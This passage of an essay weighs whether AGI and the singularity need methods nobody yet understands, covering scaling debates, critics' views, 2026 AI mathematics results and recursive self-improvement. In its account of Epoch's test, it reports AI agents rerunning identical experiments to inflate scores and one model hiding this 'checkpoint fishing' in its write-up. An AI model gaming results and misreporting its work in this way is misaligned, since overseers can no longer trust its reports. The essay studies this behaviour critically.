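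This doesn't follow as easily as Deutsch suggests. People can often recognise a good answer that they could not have produced. Similarly, a proof checker can verify a proof without containing it, so a program can use the checker to search for a proof that is new to everybody. Deutsch's argument is stronger for explanations in physics or history, because it is much harder to write a checker for those. But evolution produced human creativity without any theory of creativity. Deutsch considers whether programmers could repeat this by letting simple AIs evolve in a virtual world. He objects that success would make it the most immoral experiment in history, because of the suffering it would probably involve. This moral objection to trying gives little reason to think that programmers must understand creativity before they can produce it.

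Deutsch's view also gives little support to the claim that the singularity is far off. He points out that humans can create explanations and other apes cannot, so the difference must lie in the relatively few genes that distinguish people from chimpanzees. He therefore finds it plausible that only one idea is missing, though it would have to be "one of the best ideas ever". The genetic argument is weaker than it looks, because the human additions may only work together with abilities that apes already have. But if he is right about the single idea, it would be a new method that runs on existing computers.

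Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularise the term AGI, replied to Deutsch in *The Real Reasons We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2012). He agreed that universality makes AGI possible but disagreed that a philosophical breakthrough has to come first. He blamed weak computers, too little funding, and the difficulty of getting the many different parts of intelligence to work together, which is slow and unrewarding work because each part does little on its own. Computing power and funding have since grown enormously, and AI systems have gained new abilities without anyone supplying the theory that Deutsch asked for. Goertzel's emphasis on combining parts has less support so far, because he expected to assemble a mind from many specialised algorithms, and most of the progress has come from training one general kind of neural network at a far larger scale.

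## Whether today's AI methods are enough

If ordinary computers can in principle do whatever a brain does, the first step of the argument depends on whether people could reach AGI, and then superintelligence, by continuing to build AI systems roughly as they do now. Researchers disagree, and several of the best-known doubters helped invent the current methods.

### How the leading systems learn

Engineers train a leading language model in stages, starting with pretraining. The model receives a passage of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The training program then calculates the error, or loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0 if the model was certain of that token, about 0.7 if it gave the token an even chance, and about 4.6 if it gave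 it one chance in a hundred. After each batch of text, the program slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, in the direction that would have reduced the loss.

The next stage is training by reward. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a checker scores them, and the program adjusts the parameters to make the better attempts more likely. This works best where checking is easy and exact, as in mathematics and programming. Genewein and colleagues report that these later stages have begun to use more computing power than pretraining. The finished model can also use extra computation when it answers a question, by writing out its reasoning, trying several approaches or running other programs. Its parameters stay fixed during this process, so it keeps nothing it has worked out unless the surrounding software saves a written record.

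The returns to scaling are unusually regular. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI, led by Jared Kaplan, found that the loss follows a power law, falling as the computing power used in pretraining increases, with an exponent of about 0.05. Each tenfold increase in computing power therefore cuts the remaining loss by about 11 per cent (10⁻⁰·⁰⁵ ≈ 0.89). These reductions are small, but they have continued over many orders of magnitude, and models with slightly lower losses have often been much more capable. The dispute over scaling is largely about which abilities a model will have at a given loss, which the formula does not predict.

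### The case that scaling is enough

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, is one of the most prominent defenders of scaling. He discussed it with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* that Amodei's basic view has not changed since 2017. Amodei thinks a handful of things matter: computing power, the amount and quality of data, the length of training, an objective that keeps working at larger scales, and some technical conditions that keep training stable. The list includes no theory of intelligence and no special machinery for reasoning or common sense.

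When Patel pointed out that models do not learn on the job as people do, Amodei thought this probably wouldn't matter. He said that a model starts out blanker than a human baby, and that what it picks up from a long prompt falls somewhere between human short-term and long-term learning. He put the chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90 per cent. He had earlier predicted that AI would write 90 per cent of code within three to six months. He says this happened at Anthropic, but Mowshowitz, who agrees with him about much else, calls the prediction clearly wrong.

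Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the RAND Corporation, call people with this view "scaling maximalists". The name makes them sound more extreme than they are, because they also expect small improvements to the method. Scaling maximalists argue that nobody has given a principled reason why scaling laws should fail at any particular size. They also point out that a single network trained only to predict text could also translate, write programs and answer medical questions, which suggests that it had learned something general.

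Another argument for scaling does not require any single system to become more intelligent. Genewein and colleagues imagine millions or billions of human-level systems, each running far faster than a person. They say it would be hard to deny that such a population was a superintelligence, so the main uncertainty would be whether the supply of chips, energy and money could keep growing for long enough. This is a good reason to think that scaling could take AI from AGI to superintelligence, but it does not show how to reach AGI, which is where most critics expect difficulties.

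Anyone who argues that scaling is enough has to show both that the trend will continue and that it leads to general intelligence. A shortage of data could stop the trend. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that language models will have used up the good public text between 2026 and 2032, and it is unclear how well text written by models can replace it. On whether the trend leads to general intelligence, Genewein and colleagues point out that more computing power does little for a crude search in almost any realistic problem, even chess. Most of the gains come from searching more cleverly. Expecting scaling to be enough therefore also means assuming that training will keep producing cleverer ways to search.

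### What the critics think is missing

Yann LeCun shared a Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for his work on neural networks. Before leaving Meta in 2025, he said, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." He thinks AI needs a world model, an internal model of how things behave that lets a system predict the results of its actions. The Transformer article *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* uses driving to illustrate the gap between human and AI learning. Its author learned enough to pass a driving test in little more than a working week of practice, while Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation.

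LeCun proposes a design called JEPA (Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture). It compresses what the system sees into a short summary and learns to predict the summary of what comes next. Predicting video pixel by pixel would waste computation on details nobody could predict, such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind. To act, the system predicts the summary that each of several sequences of actions would lead to, then picks the sequence whose summary is closest to its goal. A robot using one of Meta's versions could move objects it had never seen. LeCun has since founded a company, AMI Labs, to develop the idea.

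He has been wrong about what text can teach. Everybody knows that pushing a table also moves the object on it, but in 2022 he believed that no text explains this, and said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it from text. Language models were answering such questions correctly within about a year. That doesn't prove that they could control a robot, which was his larger concern. He is less pessimistic about timing than his reputation suggests. Sarma and colleagues quote him as saying in 2024 that human-level AI "will take several years if not a decade", though it might take much longer.

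Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, wants to combine neural networks with symbolic AI, the older approach in which programmers write explicit rules. A rule for addition works for any two numbers, however large, because it applies to variables rather than particular examples. A network that has learned addition from examples may fail on numbers longer than those it has seen. In *This AI combo could unlock human-level intelligence*, Jones describes combinations of the two approaches as one of the most fashionable areas of AI research.

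Marcus published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. The title was a poor forecast of progress. But leading models now routinely run programs and proof checkers, which are symbolic tools, and in 2025 Marcus said that this had vindicated him. He is partly right, since exact rules do help. The labs got this benefit, though, by letting a language model call outside programs, without having to redesign the network around symbols.

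François Chollet, a former Google engineer, objects to the way people measure progress in AI. In 2019 he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. By this definition, a program that has played a hundred million games of chess may be very skilled without being very intelligent. He designed a set of puzzles, ARC, to test intelligence separately from skill. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Most are easy for people. GPT-3 solved none of them in 2020, and GPT-4o solved about 5 per cent in 2024, after an enormous increase in scale.

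In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a model trained by reward to reason at length, scored 76 per cent on Chollet's test, and 88 per cent with far more computation. Chollet accepted the result as a real breakthrough, but said it needed a new idea and could not have been achieved by giving GPT-4 more computing power. In 2025 he cut his estimate of the time to AGI from about ten years to about five. He has changed his mind the most openly of the five critics, and his reason partly supports both sides. Pure scaling had failed his test for four years, as he expected, but the labs then passed it with a new method that took them a couple of years to develop.

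Ilya Sutskever helped build AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, so he is unlikely to underrate scale. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that he divides recent AI history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and then a second age of research. He thinks that models generalise far worse than people do. He compares them to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins every contest, but who will probably have a worse career than a talented student who practised for 100 hours. He expected a system that learns as well as a person to arrive within five to twenty years. His company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion, but he has not said publicly what he thinks the missing method is.

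Richard Sutton is a critic of scaling whom its defenders often quote. His essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) argued that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. Sutton disagrees with the many people who took language models as proof of this, because the models get their knowledge from text that people wrote. In a September 2025 interview, he said that the models imitate what people say, have no goals in the world and cannot learn from what happens to them. He wants systems that learn continually from their own experience.

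Sutton and Andrew Barto worked out much of the mathematics for this in the 1980s. In their method, temporal difference learning, a system uses a later prediction to correct an earlier one. For example, a driver leaves work expecting to be home in 30 minutes. After 5 minutes she meets a traffic jam and expects to need another 40. She can raise her first estimate to 45 right away, without waiting until she gets home. A system that learns this way can improve continually, whereas today's language models stop changing when their training ends. Sutton expects such systems to overtake language models eventually and to be another example of his bitter lesson. Labs have already moved some way towards his approach by training models with rewards, though this training usually ends before the public gets the model.

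### How large a change they want

LeCun, Marcus, Chollet and Sutton all want new algorithms, which belong on the second of the four levels of new computation, the level of method. Sutskever hasn't described his method, but according to Transformer he expects the field to go "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". None of the five asks for a new kind of machine, so their objections don't support the idea that superintelligence needs something a digital computer cannot do. Most of the missing ideas have also already been conceived. LeCun's design has been in print since 2022 and Sutton's basic method for about four decades, but nobody has yet made either work well enough to replace language models.

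Whether these proposals amount to a paradigm shift depends on how the term is defined. Genewein and colleagues count a change as an evolution if a large community is already working on it with models of the size that the leading labs use, so the classification depends partly on what is popular among researchers. Continual learning counts as an evolution, but training by reward from the start, without first predicting human text, is on their list of possible shifts. Sutton wants both. Building a reliable world model into today's systems would be an evolution, while a design based on explicit world models might be a shift. LeCun's programme could be either, depending on how much of the language model it keeps.

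They expect true paradigm shifts to come mainly when researchers have run out of ways to improve the existing paradigm. If so, the need for a shift will become clear only late, and a long list of current faults is not good evidence that one is needed. For example, models trained in 2022 had serious faults in long calculations, and reinforcement learning removed many of them without replacing the transformer.

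Sarma and colleagues divide the doubters by how much they think deep learning must change. Those who think it needs a few specific innovations tend to expect AGI between the mid-2030s and the 2040s. The most sceptical, among whom the RAND report places Marcus, think that deep learning has fundamental limits and that AGI may not come until the 2050s or later. The scaling maximalists expect it between the late 2020s and the early 2030s. Disagreement over whether a new method is needed explains only part of this range, because two people can agree that something is missing and still differ by twenty years about how long it will take to find.

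To settle the matter, the report also proposes watching how models that cost $10 billion or more to train handle unfamiliar kinds of task, questions about cause and effect, and long, multi-step problems. Good results would make the case for scaling much stronger, while continued unreliability despite the extra computing power would do the same for the critics' case.

### The 2025 survey

People who doubt scaling often cite a survey of AI researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), published in March 2025. In it, 76 per cent of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The survey accompanied the work of a panel of 24 experienced researchers, who met between summer 2024 and spring 2025, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025).

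The survey had 475 respondents, but probably far fewer answered this question, because respondents chose which of the 17 topics to answer questions about. Only 31 per cent chose embodied AI, which covers robots and other systems with bodies. For the chapter that Brooks led, *AI Perception vs. Reality*, which warns that such self-selection can cause bias, the figure was 36 per cent. If about a third of the respondents chose the questions on AGI, the 76 per cent would be about 120 of 160 people. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* adds that 67 per cent of all respondents worked in universities and 53 per cent in North America. Only 19 per cent worked for companies, which train most of the largest models.

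The wording of the survey question matters more than the numbers. "Current AI approaches" covers much more than language models, which makes the result more striking, but "scaling up" leaves out every improvement except size. A researcher who expected AGI by 2030, through today's models with better memory and continual learning, could still have answered "very unlikely". The survey is therefore good evidence that academic researchers did not believe in pure scaling in early 2025, but weak evidence that they thought AGI was far away, and no evidence that they thought it required something inconceivable. They also answered when models trained to reason at length were new, before any of the results of 2026.

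### The mathematics of 2026

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes the problem as simple to explain and mathematically deep. Progress soon became much faster. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), published in August, examined several well-known lists of open problems and found three problems that mathematicians had solved with AI since the start of the year. In September OpenAI's model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, in 88 hours.

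OpenAI then gave the same model about 4,000 open problems and released results on 372 of them on 6 October. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that the model fully solved 63 per cent of these and solved special cases of another 27 per cent. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Mowshowitz notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that a week earlier forecasters had expected a proof around 2035.

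In December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been solved in six months, more than were solved from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four.

OpenAI's results don't seem to have come from simply trying enormous numbers of possibilities. Such a search can sometimes find counterexamples, but Leech and colleagues found that only 21 per cent of the results were counterexamples. Each result took about three hours of the computation that ordinary paying customers use, worth very roughly $100 to $1,000. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, most came from a single prompt. The answers weren't in the training data either, since nobody had known them.

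These results also weaken LeCun's 2023 argument that a model which writes one token at a time must eventually go wrong. If each token has an independent chance e of taking the answer off course, the chance that an answer of n tokens stays correct is (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be right 37 per cent of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens almost never. Leech and colleagues estimate that each of OpenAI's results took between 1 and 20 million tokens. At that error rate, a long proof would have been almost impossible, even if the model had divided these tokens among many separate attempts. The formula is correct, but the argument wrongly assumes that errors are permanent. A model that has learned to check its work can notice a mistake and go back.

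Marcus made a more specific prediction in 2022, when he offered Elon Musk a bet that no AI would manage at least three of five tasks by 2029. One was to turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a computer-checkable form. Alpöge and Claude did this for the Riemann hypothesis, and 42 per cent of OpenAI's results came with complete computer-checkable proofs, so that task looks nearly finished. Another was to write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description. AI has come close to this too. Genewein and colleagues mention a 500,000-line program whose developer used AI to translate it into another programming language in under two weeks, although translating a program is easier than designing one. A third was to work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, which no robot can do. The other two were to watch a film and to read a novel, and to answer questions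 about the plot and characters of each reliably. If AI finishes the proof and coding tasks, Marcus can win only if it fails all three of the others.

Results in mathematics are weaker evidence about the rest of intelligence, because few other subjects have anything like a proof checker to train against. Amodei concedes this is a concern but says skills learned on checkable tasks do carry over to other tasks. The most famous result also involved human help. Alpöge found the simpler setting in which the central ideas worked and steered Claude to the right analogy. By his account, Claude then far outpaced him.

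It is also unclear how much scaling contributed to these results. The models are unreleased, and OpenAI published its prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten problems, so outsiders can't tell whether the training included an important new idea. If it didn't, present methods can do original work at the highest level in at least one subject. If it did, the critics were right that something was missing, but a lab found it quickly and ran it on existing chips. Either case gives little support to the view that the singularity must wait a long time for an unimaginable kind of computing.

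### Broader tests

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of questions that specialists wrote to be hard for AI, covers many more subjects. Sarma and colleagues report that early models scored roughly 8 to 11 per cent and that the best model had reached 37 per cent by early 2026. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 using tools. But the exam's questions all have known answers, and being good at such questions is only part of what AGI requires.

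The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary work. It tests AI systems on real freelance projects that clients had paid for, in areas such as design and data analysis, and counts how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best system succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. The strongest public model still fails on most projects, some of which are no doubt far easier for a person than proving a theorem. But the success rate rose about sixteenfold without any publicly known replacement of the transformer.

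This unevenness is roughly what Chollet and Sutskever would predict, since the models do best where they have had the most practice. But the critics' argument also requires the weak areas to stay weak as the models improve, and in 2026 most of them didn't. The first step of the argument is true if "today's computing" means the systems now on sale. If the phrase means today's methods with several more years of scaling and ordinary improvement, nobody has shown that the step is true, and the 2026 results make it less likely.

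### Patel's change of mind

Patel, who had been one of the more careful doubters, argued in 2025 that AGI was not close because a language model cannot learn a job over several months as a new employee does. He was still pressing Amodei on the point in February 2026. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By mid-October, according to HotAir's *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?* (2026), he was telling the economist Tyler Cowen that systems able to match people at every kind of thinking were a couple of years away. In an essay on 13 November he said a major reason for the change was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* quotes his new forecast that by 2030 AI will be at least as good as the best human experts "in every field".

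Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, describes several other forecasters who moved their dates forward in the same month, after METR reported on the pace of AI research, and complains that many should have done so earlier. A change of opinion is weaker evidence than a test result, and people who talk to one another can make the same mistake. Patel's change is still informative because he had said in advance what he thought was missing.

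Dwarkesh Patel now believes that AI as good as the best human AI researchers is a couple of years away, and possibly only a couple of months, Buntz reports in *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement*. If he is right, today's methods don't have to produce general intelligence themselves, as long as they can produce an AI researcher that can find whatever they lack.

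## Whether AI could find the missing method itself

Step 3 of the argument is that nobody can yet conceive the computation that the singularity needs. Step 5 is the conclusion that the singularity is far off, or that present trends are no evidence about its date. Both steps depend on the assumption that only people will search for this computation. If machines can search too, they might soon find a method that no person has thought of, and trends in computing power would then be evidence about the date.

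Good's 1965 argument is the simplest form of this reply, but his intelligence explosion starts only once people have built an ultraintelligent machine, and building one may already require the missing method. The reply therefore has to start from a weaker machine that can do useful research before it surpasses people at everything. Genewein and colleagues suggest that even if the present kind of neural network never reaches AGI, AI systems below that level could still speed up the search for a replacement.

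They divide recursive improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, into three mechanisms named after kinds of human evolution. In the genetic kind, AI systems improve the designs of their successors, including network architectures, training methods and chips. In the memetic kind, they produce proofs, programs and other data from which later systems learn. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go this way. Its design stayed the same while it repeatedly searched for good moves and trained on the results, which improved its next search. In the cooperative kind, specialised systems divide the work and reinvest the resources they save. Only the genetic kind could directly produce a new method. The other two could make AI far more capable without a new method, which would count against step 1 instead.

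### Whether the search needs what it is looking for

Sarma and colleagues record the counterclaim that present architectures may be unable either to reach AGI or to invent the architectures that would. On this view, a breakthrough such as a good way of building world models requires a conceptual leap that today's systems cannot reliably make, so people will have to make it first.

Finding a method doesn't always require the abilities that the method provides. Deep Blue's engineers could not have beaten the world champion themselves, and evolution produced human brains without any intelligence. The claim that current models can't find the missing method therefore has to be based on some particular weakness in them, not just on their lack of the abilities it would provide.

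Genewein and colleagues discuss a possible obstacle, which they call the abstraction barrier. Language models learn mostly from text, in which people have already divided the world into concepts such as force and cause. Alexander Lerchner, a coauthor, argues that computation cannot discover such basic concepts without an agent that experiences the world and connects symbols to it. To illustrate the concern, Genewein and colleagues imagine training a modern model on as much text as today's models get, but with only the science known before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity.

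A model limited to the knowledge of 1650 probably could not derive modern physics, but no single person in 1650 could have either. Physicists needed about two and a half centuries of intermediate ideas and experiments. A fairer test is whether the model could take the next step, such as inventing calculus. New AI methods are also easier to test than new physics, because researchers can try out a training method entirely on a computer.

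### Improving a known score

AI agents, models that run programs and work through long tasks on their own, already do well at research when success can be measured numerically. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents try to correct ten faults in language models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents proposed training methods and data, tested them on public benchmarks and tried again. Their best methods reduced all ten faults and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents had experimented on.

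The study also compared the agents' methods with ideas from experienced researchers. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, while the human researchers closed 20 per cent. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results, so agents may not need human suggestions once a problem is well defined. But people had defined these problems by choosing the faults, building the benchmarks and deciding that the remedy would be further training of an existing model. People had also defined the problem in an earlier study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which agents beat human researchers at training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one.

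Public contests give similar evidence. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. METR (2026) notes that, as of April, four recent contributions came from AI agents, though the models may have met relevant ideas in their training data. In a version run by the company Prime Intellect, the agents knew that a better method existed, whereas people looking for a new paradigm don't know whether there is one. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that in a comparable image recognition contest, two earlier models mostly just shortened the training schedule. The newer Claude Fable added innovations to a solution that the other two could not improve.

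ASI-ARCH, an AI system, comes closer to inventing an architecture. AI Central's *Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that the system ran 1,773 experiments on its own and found 105 designs for "linear attention" with state-of-the-art results. An ordinary transformer compares every part of a text with every other part, so the computation this takes grows with the square of the text's length. With linear attention, it grows only in proportion to the length. The designs are literally new architectures, but researchers had worked on linear attention for years before ASI-ARCH began, and Genewein and colleagues treat designs of this general kind as evolutions of the present paradigm.

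### Open research questions

Agents have done much worse when they also had to come up with the idea. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips and no internet access. Epoch compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

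Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain on a generous count, but it made training much slower. Epoch put the figure at 15 per cent after allowing for the slowdown, and even that seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models also reran nearly identical experiments and kept the best scores, which makes a useless method look good. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of twenty identical runs will on average be almost two points above the true level. Fable 5 described its reruns in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up.

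Epoch also tried two newer models that had probably learned about SDPO in training. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the method, and Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original. These results are a problem for both the claim and the reply, because they suggest that conceiving an idea is only part of the difficulty, and that a model can know the idea and still fail to make it work.

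Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found much the same with a different design. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. The original papers' authors then graded the agents' papers as they would grade submissions to a leading conference. The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers received overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

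The agents proposed directions very close to those the human authors had taken, but rejected them after testing on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. When AI reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments, and they finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A second run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had nearly all the same faults. Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew they were grading AI-written work. But the agents scored 3 and 2 out of 4 for originality, so their main weakness was probably judging and developing ideas.

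A larger benchmark, *Into the Unknown* (2026), removes most of the need for an original idea. A scientist supplies the direction, and the agent must write a follow-up to an existing paper, given that paper's code and data. Nine leading agents produced 135 papers, and none met all three of the benchmark's conditions.

These tests are closer to invention than the contests are, but none of them required a paradigm shift. SDPO is a better way of training existing models, and the other two studies involved ordinary research questions. If the agents of mid-2026 could not reliably do ordinary research alone, they were unlikely to replace the whole method alone. Labs have since released stronger models, and AI has proved famous mathematical conjectures, so an AI that is weak at one kind of research may be strong at another. But a proof can be checked, and there may be no comparable test for a new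 paradigm. Early versions may even score worse than the methods they later replace, as neural networks did for years before AlexNet, and an agent that keeps only what raises the score would discard them.

### Whether AI is speeding up the labs

AI could also help people find a new method without being able to find it alone. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents were much better at monitoring training runs than at launching them, and OpenAI says people remain central to the work.

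Google DeepMind's statements are harder to reconcile. In October 2026, according to Decrypt, it reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. That month, as therandomarchivist recounts in *2027*, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was "starting to get onto that RSI ...", where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement. In an interview that The News International reported on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, called such improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

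The October report is backed by measurements, so it deserves more weight than remarks in interviews, though the two may be compatible. Sarma and colleagues point out that labs may need more automation just to keep up their present pace. If so, AI could be contributing a great deal while the trend stays the same.

80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and concluded that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI's help with research. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind that figure from the public version, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. The estimate also covers only abilities that are easy to measure. This faster progress could consist entirely of refinements, a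 possibility that Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* raises about automated research in general.

### Thorstad's objections

Even if AI speeds up research now, Thorstad doubts that the process can sustain itself. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold, and the industry kept up its pace only by spending far more on research. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same decline because the remaining problems are harder no matter who works on them.

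Genewein and colleagues accept that ideas get harder to find, but reply that the number of artificial researchers could grow much faster than the number of human ones. At their estimated tenfold yearly growth in effective compute, a lab could run eighteen times as many artificial researchers for the same cost after about fifteen months. This calculation is partly circular, because some of the growth comes from better algorithms, which are themselves a product of research. Cheaper hardware and higher spending alone give growth of 3.75 times a year, so an eighteenfold increase would take a little over two years. That is still much less than four decades, though more researchers would not help if they all had to wait for the same experiments.

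Such waiting is an example of Thorstad's second objection, bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Some bottlenecks may also be invisible until others disappear. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* cites energy supplies for data centres, whose importance people did not recognise until companies began investing hundreds of billions of dollars in them. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

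Thorstad also warns against projecting a short period of fast growth far into the future. A well-known model from 1960, fitted to past world population growth, implied that the population would become infinite in 2026. Anthropic's doubled pace is likewise a single observation from one company over about a year. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the feedback from AI to better AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In a simple model, each gain leads to a further gain r times as large, and the process sustains itself when r reaches 1. Naam's estimate implies an r between 0.1 and 0.2, so an initial improvement of 10 per cent would grow to no more than 12.5 per cent. He made the estimate before METR published its findings, and he says better data could change it.

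These objections are strong against an explosion that continues through many orders of magnitude, but much weaker against the reply to steps 3 and 5, which needs AI to help find only one missing method. Thorstad allows that falling productivity may not seriously threaten research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". Even a tenfold speed-up would cut a thirty-year search to three years, and a new paradigm may open up easy discoveries again. The objections would be strong here too if the missing method were very far beyond current knowledge, but nobody has shown that it is.

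### What would count as a shift made by AI

AI will probably become competitive in large research projects before it produces a shift in method. METR (2026) observes that agents currently outperform people on small budgets but fall behind on large ones, because the returns to additional spending diminish faster for agents. If this difference disappeared across all the main kinds of AI research, AI research would count as automated under many definitions.

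For a shift of method, an AI system would have to propose a way of building or training AI that was not in its training data and that no person had suggested to it. The proposal would have to be more than an improved version of the present method, and it would have to beat that method at full scale. The most convincing evidence would be a leading lab rebuilding its main models around such a proposal, though a lab might well keep a valuable new method secret. Muon, a rule for adjusting a model's parameters, is a modest human precedent. It began in the NanoGPT speedrun, and labs have since used it to train large models such as Kimi K2.

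In a more open test, researchers could train a model only on text from before 2017, give it the computing power of that time, and see whether it came up with something like the transformer. Success would be impressive, even though the transformer built on attention, a technique researchers were already using in other networks. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the model would have less training text than today's models and almost all the human experts of 2016 failed to invent the transformer too.

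## Not yet understood, or beyond understanding

Almost no AI researcher in 2016 had thought of the transformer. After Google researchers published it in 2017, others quickly understood it well enough to build their own, though nobody can fully explain why it works so well. So saying that the computation behind the singularity "cannot yet be understood" could mean that nobody has thought of it, that humans could never understand it, or that people could build it without knowing why it works. These possibilities have very different implications for when such a machine might arrive.

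### Ideas nobody has had

The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that scientists regularly miss important ideas. They often rule out every explanation they can think of except one, then accept that one. Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation for the mixed record*, compares this to a murder in a secluded manor with five suspects. Evidence that clears four of them proves the fifth guilty only if nobody else could have got in. Stanford thinks that in fundamental science, the list of explanations considered is usually incomplete.

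Stanford's main examples come from nineteenth-century biology. Charles Darwin thought that each part of a parent's body gave off particles that grew into the same part in the child. According to *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (Ruhmkorff, 2011), Darwin did not consider that the same hereditary material might have shaped both parent and child. August Weismann did not think of a way for a specialised cell, such as a skin cell, to keep a complete copy of the body's hereditary information. The overlooked ideas fitted the evidence of the time, and biologists later accepted them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* describes a similar sequence in physics, from Aristotle's mechanics to Descartes's and then to Newton's. Stanford concludes that today's scientists are probably missing good alternatives too, though he concedes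 that history can't prove it.

Patrick Forber and Peter Godfrey-Smith replied that Stanford had shown the limits of individual scientists, not of science. Darwin and Weismann belonged to a small community at an early stage of their subject, and other biologists soon found what they had missed. Stanford answers that the possibilities may be unlimited, so scientists would never exhaust them. Ruhmkorff objects that being bad at noticing tigers does not show that there is always another tiger. He also thinks the sample is biased, because Stanford studied only theories that scientists later replaced, which were bound to have had a better rival.

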